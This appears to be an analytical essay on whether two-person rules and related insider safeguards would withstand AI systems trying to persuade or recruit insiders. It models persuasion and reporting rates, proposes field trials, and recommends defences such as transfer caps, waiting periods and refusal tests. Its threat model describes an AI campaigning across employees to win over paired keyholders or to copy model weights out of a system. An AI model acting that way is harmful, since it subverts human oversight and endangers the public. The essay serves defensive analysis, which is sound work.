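Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks it is easy to persuade people but hard to get their attention. The experiments paid participants for their attention, whereas a busy guard can ignore a stranger's messages. Linch, writing for the research group Forethought, puts AI's present persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional, and gives more weight to how few effects are visible in the world than to the laboratory results. Velez and colleagues likewise conclude that covert persuasion by chatbots may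 be weaker than many people fear.

The safeguards also benefit because changing an insider's opinion may not be enough to make them act. An insider who comes to agree that the employer is doing wrong may still be unwilling to risk prison over it. The petition experiments suggest that AI is best at mobilizing people who already agree with the position it argues for, and screening removes at least some of those people from sensitive posts.

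A persuaded insider also has to carry out the act. An AI can send a launch officer any number of messages, but the officer still has to turn the key beside a colleague who may refuse. The officer also has to stay convinced until then, when the AI may be unable to send another message. Finally, an AI that contacts many employees gives each of them a chance to report it. Participants in the persuasion experiments were not responsible for reporting anyone, so the experiments did not test reporting, which is one of the main defenses.

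Both sides extrapolate from evidence about voters, donors and scam victims to insiders, whom none of the experiments studied. The case for the safeguards seems stronger when an AI has to change an insider's loyalties and two people must act in the same room than when it only has to deceive people about a fact. The Arup employee, for example, seems to have believed that the payments were proper. Deceived people don't need the courage to break a rule, and if the second approver works in another building and sees the same forged evidence, the two approvers also lose the protection of acting in the same room.

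### Which assumption decides the answer

The earlier formulas for correlation and reporting can show how much these disagreements matter. In the example of the organization with 200 employees in 100 fixed pairs, an AI works through the pairs one at a time. It approaches the second member only if the first agrees, and one report ends the campaign.

Suppose that the persuasion rate is 1 percent, the reporting rate is 5 percent and the correlation between partners is 0.1. As before, the chance of winning over both members of a given pair is 0.00109. The chance that the pair produces a report is about 0.0504. The AI therefore gets a complete pair before the first report with a probability of about

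0.00109/(0.00109 + 0.0504) = 2 percent.

The persuasion rate could be far from 1 percent. About one in 100,000 Americans with a security clearance has been convicted of spying. That figure probably underestimates the rate, since most of the others never received an offer. The petition result of about 20 percent probably overestimates it by a lot. Nobody has measured the other two numbers for this kind of insider either, so the table uses wide ranges for them.

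| Persuasion rate | Half report, partners independent | 5% report, correlation 0.1 | 0.5% report, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | almost 0 | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2% | 32% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 12% | 80% |
| 20% | 6% | 49% | 96% |

The persuasion rate has the largest effect over these ranges, raising the chance of defeat in the middle column from one in 50,000 to about one in two. If fewer than one insider in a thousand would agree to a serious breach, the two-person rule holds at least 96 percent of the time, even when reports are rare and partners tend to make the same choice. If the rate is between 1 and 5 percent, the rule's success depends mainly on whether people report and how much the partners have in common. A shared assistant could both discourage reporting and make the partners more alike.

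These figures assume that a report arrives in time. If the AI approaches everybody at once and finishes before anyone responds, the middle estimate for a persuasion rate of 1 percent rises from 2 percent to about 10 percent. A campaign that large would almost certainly produce a report, so the compromised pair would have to act quickly. Two people who approve requests on screen could act within minutes, but two guards who need to be on duty together might have to wait days.

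### The experiment that would settle it

The missing figures could come from a field trial with vetted employees. Staff at several institutions would consent to a possible test within the following year. Researchers would randomly assign pairs to a human recruiter, an AI recruiter, a shared AI assistant that gave both partners the same bad advice, or no intervention. Each test would lead to an act that looked like a serious breach but was secretly harmless, such as opening a dummy safe. The researchers would record who went through with it, who reported it and how soon, and how often partners made the same choice.

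By the rule of three, the trial could put the persuasion rate below about 0.1 percent only if 3,000 people faced the AI recruiter and none agreed. If 30 of them agreed, the rate would be about 1 percent and the reporting figures would become decisive. Measuring the correlation between partners would take even more people, since few pairs would include anyone who agreed.

Staff who expect a test may be more careful than usual, so the trial could make the safeguards look better than they are. It could also damage trust if managers learned who had failed. But Martin and Mercer observe that personnel security in general is based on limited empirical evidence, so even an imperfect trial would add a good deal to what is known. Researchers would need to repeat it as AI improved, because a result for one generation of models would not show how the same staff would respond to the next.

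## Strengthening and testing the safeguards

Before anyone runs such a trial, institutions can make two keyholders less likely to be swayed by the same influence, make employees more likely to report a recruiter, and limit the harm a compromised pair can do.

### Making partners less alike

To avoid a shared loyalty or grievance that a recruiter could exploit, managers can pair people who joined the organization by different routes, trained in different places and have few friends in common. In a Defense Department study cited by the Nautilus Institute, 57 percent of the Americans who spied between 1990 and 2007 did so because of divided loyalties, and only 7 percent for money alone.

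Mixed pairs leave managers with fewer possible partners for each shift, since both people still have to understand the task. Managers may also start to treat religion or family origin as evidence of disloyalty, which is unjust and gives a recruiter a new grievance to exploit. Managers can mix pairs without excluding anyone. When Indira Gandhi refused to move her Sikh guards away from her house, her security officials could have paired each one with a guard of another faith.

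Partners with different employers have no common boss who can order both to agree. But the institution has to pay for a second contract and a second set of clearances, and each employer may assume that the other is doing the checks. Bunn and Sagan report that before the Fort Hood shooting, each of two FBI-led task forces thought the other was monitoring Nidal Hasan's emails, and neither was. A written agreement should therefore state which employer is responsible for each check.

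Giving the second person a separate source of information, such as a scale reading, takes longer, and the check fails if both sources rely on the same faulty database.

Giving the partners AI assistants from different developers helps less than one might expect, because the models tend to make the same errors. Having one partner decide without AI before seeing the other's answer is safer, but that partner loses a useful tool and may secretly use it anyway. *With safety and security, more can be less* warns that the most dedicated workers will defeat any precaution that gets in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. A ban on AI is more likely to last if it covers only the final decision.

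### Making reports easier

Reporting an unusual approach should take an employee no more than a minute and shouldn't require deciding whether it was a crime. Nobody should suffer for reporting something that turns out to be innocent. Managers should overlook a small first slip if the employee reports it promptly, because people who have already accepted a dinner or answered a few questions may know the most about a recruiter. This leniency will let some people escape a penalty they deserved, and a compromised insider might admit to a dinner to hide a bribe.

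Making reporting easy also brings in more reports of innocent behavior. If 200 employees each send one report a month and each report takes 15 minutes to check, the checking takes 50 hours a month. Investigators who fall behind may stop looking. In July 2012 three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, got through four layers of fences at Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system had been setting off ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had not worked for months. The guards had apparently grown tired of responding.

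Pooling reports across sites can expose a recruiter who makes only a few approaches at each one. Suppose a recruiter approaches five people at each of 20 sites, each person has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, and investigators act only after receiving two similar reports. The chance that investigators act is 37 percent if each site keeps its reports to itself and 96 percent if all the sites send them to one office.

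Nuclear operators pool reports of safety incidents but not of security incidents. They would probably use shared security reports, since nuclear security experts surveyed in eighteen countries named incidents more often than anything else as a major reason for recent changes in security policy. Each site would have to reveal its weaknesses to outsiders, however. The pooled file would also attract spies, as the FBI's files attracted Robert Hanssen, so someone outside the office that keeps it should review who searches it.

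### Limiting what a persuaded pair can do

If both partners have been won over, the remaining protection has to come from outside the pair.

A waiting period gives other people time to notice a bad request and the pair time to reconsider. If others have a 10 percent chance of noticing it each day, a one-day wait stops 10 percent of bad requests and a seven-day wait stops 52 percent (1 − 0.9⁷). This works only if somebody outside the pair can see the pending request. Honest requests have to wait too, which tempts people to mark everything as urgent.

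**Limits on quantity.** The deceived employee at Arup sent fraudsters HK$200 million over about a week. A cap of HK$5 million a day would have kept the loss to about HK$35 million, though large honest payments would then need special approval. A patient thief can stay under a cap, as Leonid Smirnov did in 1992 when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts from the Russian plant where he worked. The institution should therefore also limit the total over several months. A cap can't help against a single catastrophic act such as a missile launch, but it can slow the copying of an AI model. If the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes can leave the system each day, copying them takes 100 days.

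A third body should be able to stop the pair's act but not start one, so that an attacker who compromises it still cannot carry out the act. American missile crews already have a power of this kind over one another's launch votes. The institution has to staff the body whenever the pair is at work. After years without a bad request, its members may stop paying attention or fear being blamed for halting a proper one.

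**Confirmation in person or over a separate channel.** Before an irreversible act, someone can confirm the order face to face or by calling a number from the organization's own directory. Calling the real finance chief would probably have exposed the Arup fraud, because it is much harder to answer another person's telephone than to imitate their voice. A call takes a few minutes, while a journey may take a day. People may skip the step when the request seems familiar, or call a number that the attacker supplied. If both people in a pair have been persuaded, neither will want to check, so a third person should make the call.

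### Why adding people can reduce safety

Scott Sagan wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* to warn that putting more guards at nuclear sites could backfire. Experts had urged the US Congress to add guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, reproduces Sagan's main arguments in *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

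Sagan argues that an extra component can bring in a fault that disables all the others. An additional aircraft engine may keep the plane flying when the others fail, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures are of this destructive kind. Suppose that each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing, which is far too high for a real engine but makes the arithmetic easy. Each then has a 4 percent chance of destroying the aircraft and a 6 percent chance of simply stopping. With *n* engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

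1 − 0.96ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ.

In this example, the risk is 10 percent with one engine, 8.2 percent with two and 11.5 percent with three. A second engine makes the aircraft safer, but a third makes it more dangerous than it would be with only one. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its 777 two engines.

Safety equipment can cause the same problem. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, two metal liners came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the liners were meant to protect other parts from molten material, and workers later removed those parts because they had no useful safety function.

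Each new guard with a gun and a pass slightly increases the danger from insiders, because that guard can do harm alone. Requiring a third signature does not increase it unless the signer also gets access to the vault.

Sagan also argues that people do less when they think others will do the work. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. *Redundancy and Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which adding members can make a team less reliable because each relies on the others' effort.

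The size of this effect matters a great deal. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) instead assumes that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

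| Guards | Each new guard costs everyone 15 points | Each new guard costs everyone 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn finds his own version more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. He had no public data on the size of the effect. He also notes that a very small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and that one traitor among twenty guards matters less in a battle than one among five.

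Sagan's last argument is that people take greater risks when they feel protected. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals at a critical joint in its booster rocket. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might stop the first seal from working. Managers at the company that made the rocket had supported a postponement, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold disabled both seals, and the explosion killed the crew. Other scholars put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's habit of accepting risks that nobody had proved unacceptable. A bank manager who feels protected by the second signature may likewise hire less carefully or keep more cash in the vault.

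*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates all three effects. Shared faults made security worse as the guard force grew, and guards leaving work to others increased the damage. Greater risk-taking did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a shared fault. These results depend on assuming that supervisors cannot keep up with the new guards, so they are better evidence for hiring more supervisors along with the guards than for keeping the force small.

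Sagan's warning applies most strongly to people who repeat other people's checks. A new person is more likely to help if they have a task nobody else has, a separate source of information and only the access that task requires.

### The rehearsed exercises at Y-12

Guards at Y-12 used to practise defending the plant against mock attackers. On 26 June 2003 they won all four battles, although a computer model had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site manager became suspicious and called in inspectors.

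The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two guards had watched computer simulations of all four mock attacks the day before the test, and concluded that the results were tainted. Several current and former guards also told the inspectors that tests had been compromised in similar ways since the mid-1980s. They said that managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would choose, and had replaced weaker guards with better ones. They also said that some guards had smeared mud or Vaseline on the sensors that registered hits from the attackers' laser guns, so that the guards could not be "killed".

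The inspectors believed these witnesses but found no documents to confirm the older stories, and two employees named by the witnesses denied the stories. An executive of Wackenhut, the guard company, said of the 2003 exercise that "there was nothing wrong with what occurred", according to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*.

Until 2003, Wackenhut's guards received "outstanding" scores in the exercises, and Bunn and Sagan put the resulting bonuses at $2.2 million. The company also helped plan the exercises, so it had both a motive and an opportunity to leak the plans. If the witnesses were right, the high scores were little evidence of how the guards would perform against attackers whose plans they had not seen.

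In August 2012, a month after the protesters broke in, an inspector found a written test in a guard supervisor's patrol car, the day before the guards were due to take it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) attributes the discovery to "mere happenstance". Officials had emailed the test to a few "trusted agents" for comment, and one forwarded it to the guard company. Supervisors there passed it on, with the answers, as a study aid. They denied any intention to cheat, which the inspectors found hard to believe. The guard company had seen the test partly because federal officials often knew too little about the guards' work to review the questions themselves.

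### Testing the second person

Mock battles test guards against outsiders. To find out whether a second person would stop a compromised partner, testers have to make a wrong request without warning and see what happens. A program could work as follows:

1. People outside the unit design the requests, and nobody who might face a test sees them. Bunn gives a further reason for using outsiders, which is that guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they leave work to one another.
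2. Staff consent when they take the post and again every year. They know that a test may come at any time, and they also know what testers may never do, such as threaten a family or exploit an illness. Anyone who objects can move to another post without losing pay.
3. A cooperating colleague makes a request with a specific fault. For example, the weight on a form may not match the scale, or a senior manager may ask for a signature without showing the file.
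4. Testers make sure that the act can do no harm, by using a dummy container or a hidden block in the software. A controller watches and can stop the test. Nobody runs one with live weapons, real patients or armed guards who might shoot. The identity-card trick at Kings Bay ended with the Americans drawing machine guns.
5. Testers mix in unusual but proper requests. Otherwise a person who refused everything would get a perfect score.
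6. They record whether the person refused, whether the person reported the request and how long it took. They explain the test the same day, and managers use the results to correct procedures, not to punish people or award bonuses.

These tests take staff time and may annoy people who feel tricked. A compromised insider can also tell a suspicious partner that an improper request is only a test. Staff therefore need a simple rule to refuse and report improper requests, even if they think the request is a test.

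### Fifty-nine refusals in a row

Testers can apply the calculation behind the rule of three to a run of refusals. If the second person refuses each wrong request with probability *R*, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is *R*ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that *R* is at least 95 percent, testers need 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which means

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4,

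so they need 59 refusals in a row. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives the same figure for factories that test samples of a product.

| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Refusals needed in a row |
|---|---|
| At least 90% refused | 29 |
| At least 95% refused | 59 |
| At least 99% refused | 299 |
| At least 99.9% refused | 2,995 |

Even an institution whose staff refuse 99 percent of wrong requests has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 59 tests without a failure (0.99⁵⁹). Testers can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but they then need 93 tests to make the same claim. They can't keep restarting after each failure until they get a clean run of 59, because a poor institution would eventually get one too.

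The tests also have to be independent, an assumption that Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, makes for similar tests of radiation detectors. Sixty requests to ten people, six each, are worth less than 60 requests to different people, because someone who refuses once will probably refuse again. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the 60 requests are worth roughly

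60/(1 + 5 × 0.2) = 30

independent ones, enough to claim only about 90 percent. Staff who hear about a test will also be more careful in the next, so testers should spread the requests over many months and change the fault each time.

Fifty-nine exercises at Y-12, at $50,000 to $85,000 each, would have cost between $3 million and $5 million. American nuclear power plants undergo such an exercise about once every three years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, so 59 exercises at one plant would take about 177 years. Testing a clerk with an improper request may take only an hour, so a long series of these tests is practical.

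A 95 percent refusal rate is also less reassuring if an insider can keep trying. Someone who asks 14 different partners has about an even chance that at least one will agree (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51 percent). The first refusal therefore has to trigger a report. These tests also measure only whether an honest partner will notice and object. They don't cover a partner whom the insider's recruiter has already won over.

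### Objections to stricter control

Delay may be fatal in an emergency. A nurse can't wait a day for permission to treat a dying patient. Waiting periods should therefore apply only to acts that are irreversible and seldom urgent, such as copying a secret or moving bomb material.

This does not fully answer the objection, because irreversible acts are occasionally urgent and will then need an emergency override. A persuader has a reason to invent an emergency, so the evidence for it should come from a source the requester does not control. Staff also need to practise using the override. In 2010 the Japanese prefecture of Niigata planned a drill for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The national safety agency advised that this would alarm residents, and the prefecture rehearsed an accident in heavy snow instead, the year before an earthquake led to the Fukushima disaster.

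Another objection is that monitoring damages trust and liberty. It can also damage security by leaving employees disgruntled and therefore more likely to become threats and less likely to report others. But some measures don't involve monitoring people. A daily limit on transfers, for example, applies equally to everyone, so no one is singled out as a suspect.

Tests and requests to report colleagues are more intrusive, but institutions can make them more acceptable by getting consent, treating complaints seriously and removing rules that serve no purpose. Roger Johnston, who led a team that looked for weaknesses in security systems at Argonne National Laboratory, estimated that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organization are pointless or harmful. Bunn and Sagan quote this estimate without supporting data, but they recommend that organizations search regularly for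 such rules. If employees still find the monitoring oppressive, the institution should reduce it, because the institution depends on their willingness to report.

Someone who gains control of the body that can halt acts could block a military response, a rescue payment or the removal of a corrupt official. To limit this, the institution can make each halt expire after a fixed time, say 72 hours, unless a separate body with different members renews it. It can also require written reasons and let several other bodies together override a halt, as several missile crews can override one that blocks a valid launch. These rules make a veto temporary, which is enough for most acts but not for those where an hour's delay would be a disaster. For those, a halt should require several people to agree, even though this may make a bad act harder to stop.

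### A checklist for an existing system

- Which irreversible acts could one person still carry out, including by changing the software, the permissions or the log?
- Could one boss, grievance, database or AI assistant mislead both partners?
- Does the second person see the original evidence, and can that person refuse without being punished?
- When did somebody last report an unusual approach, who read the report, and what did they do?
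- If both partners were compromised today, how much harm could they do before anyone else noticed?
- Who can halt the act, who can end the halt, and who chose those people?
- Have staff practised using the emergency override, and does using it set off an alarm?
- How many unannounced wrong requests have testers made in the past year, how many did staff refuse and report, and who knew about the tests beforehand?
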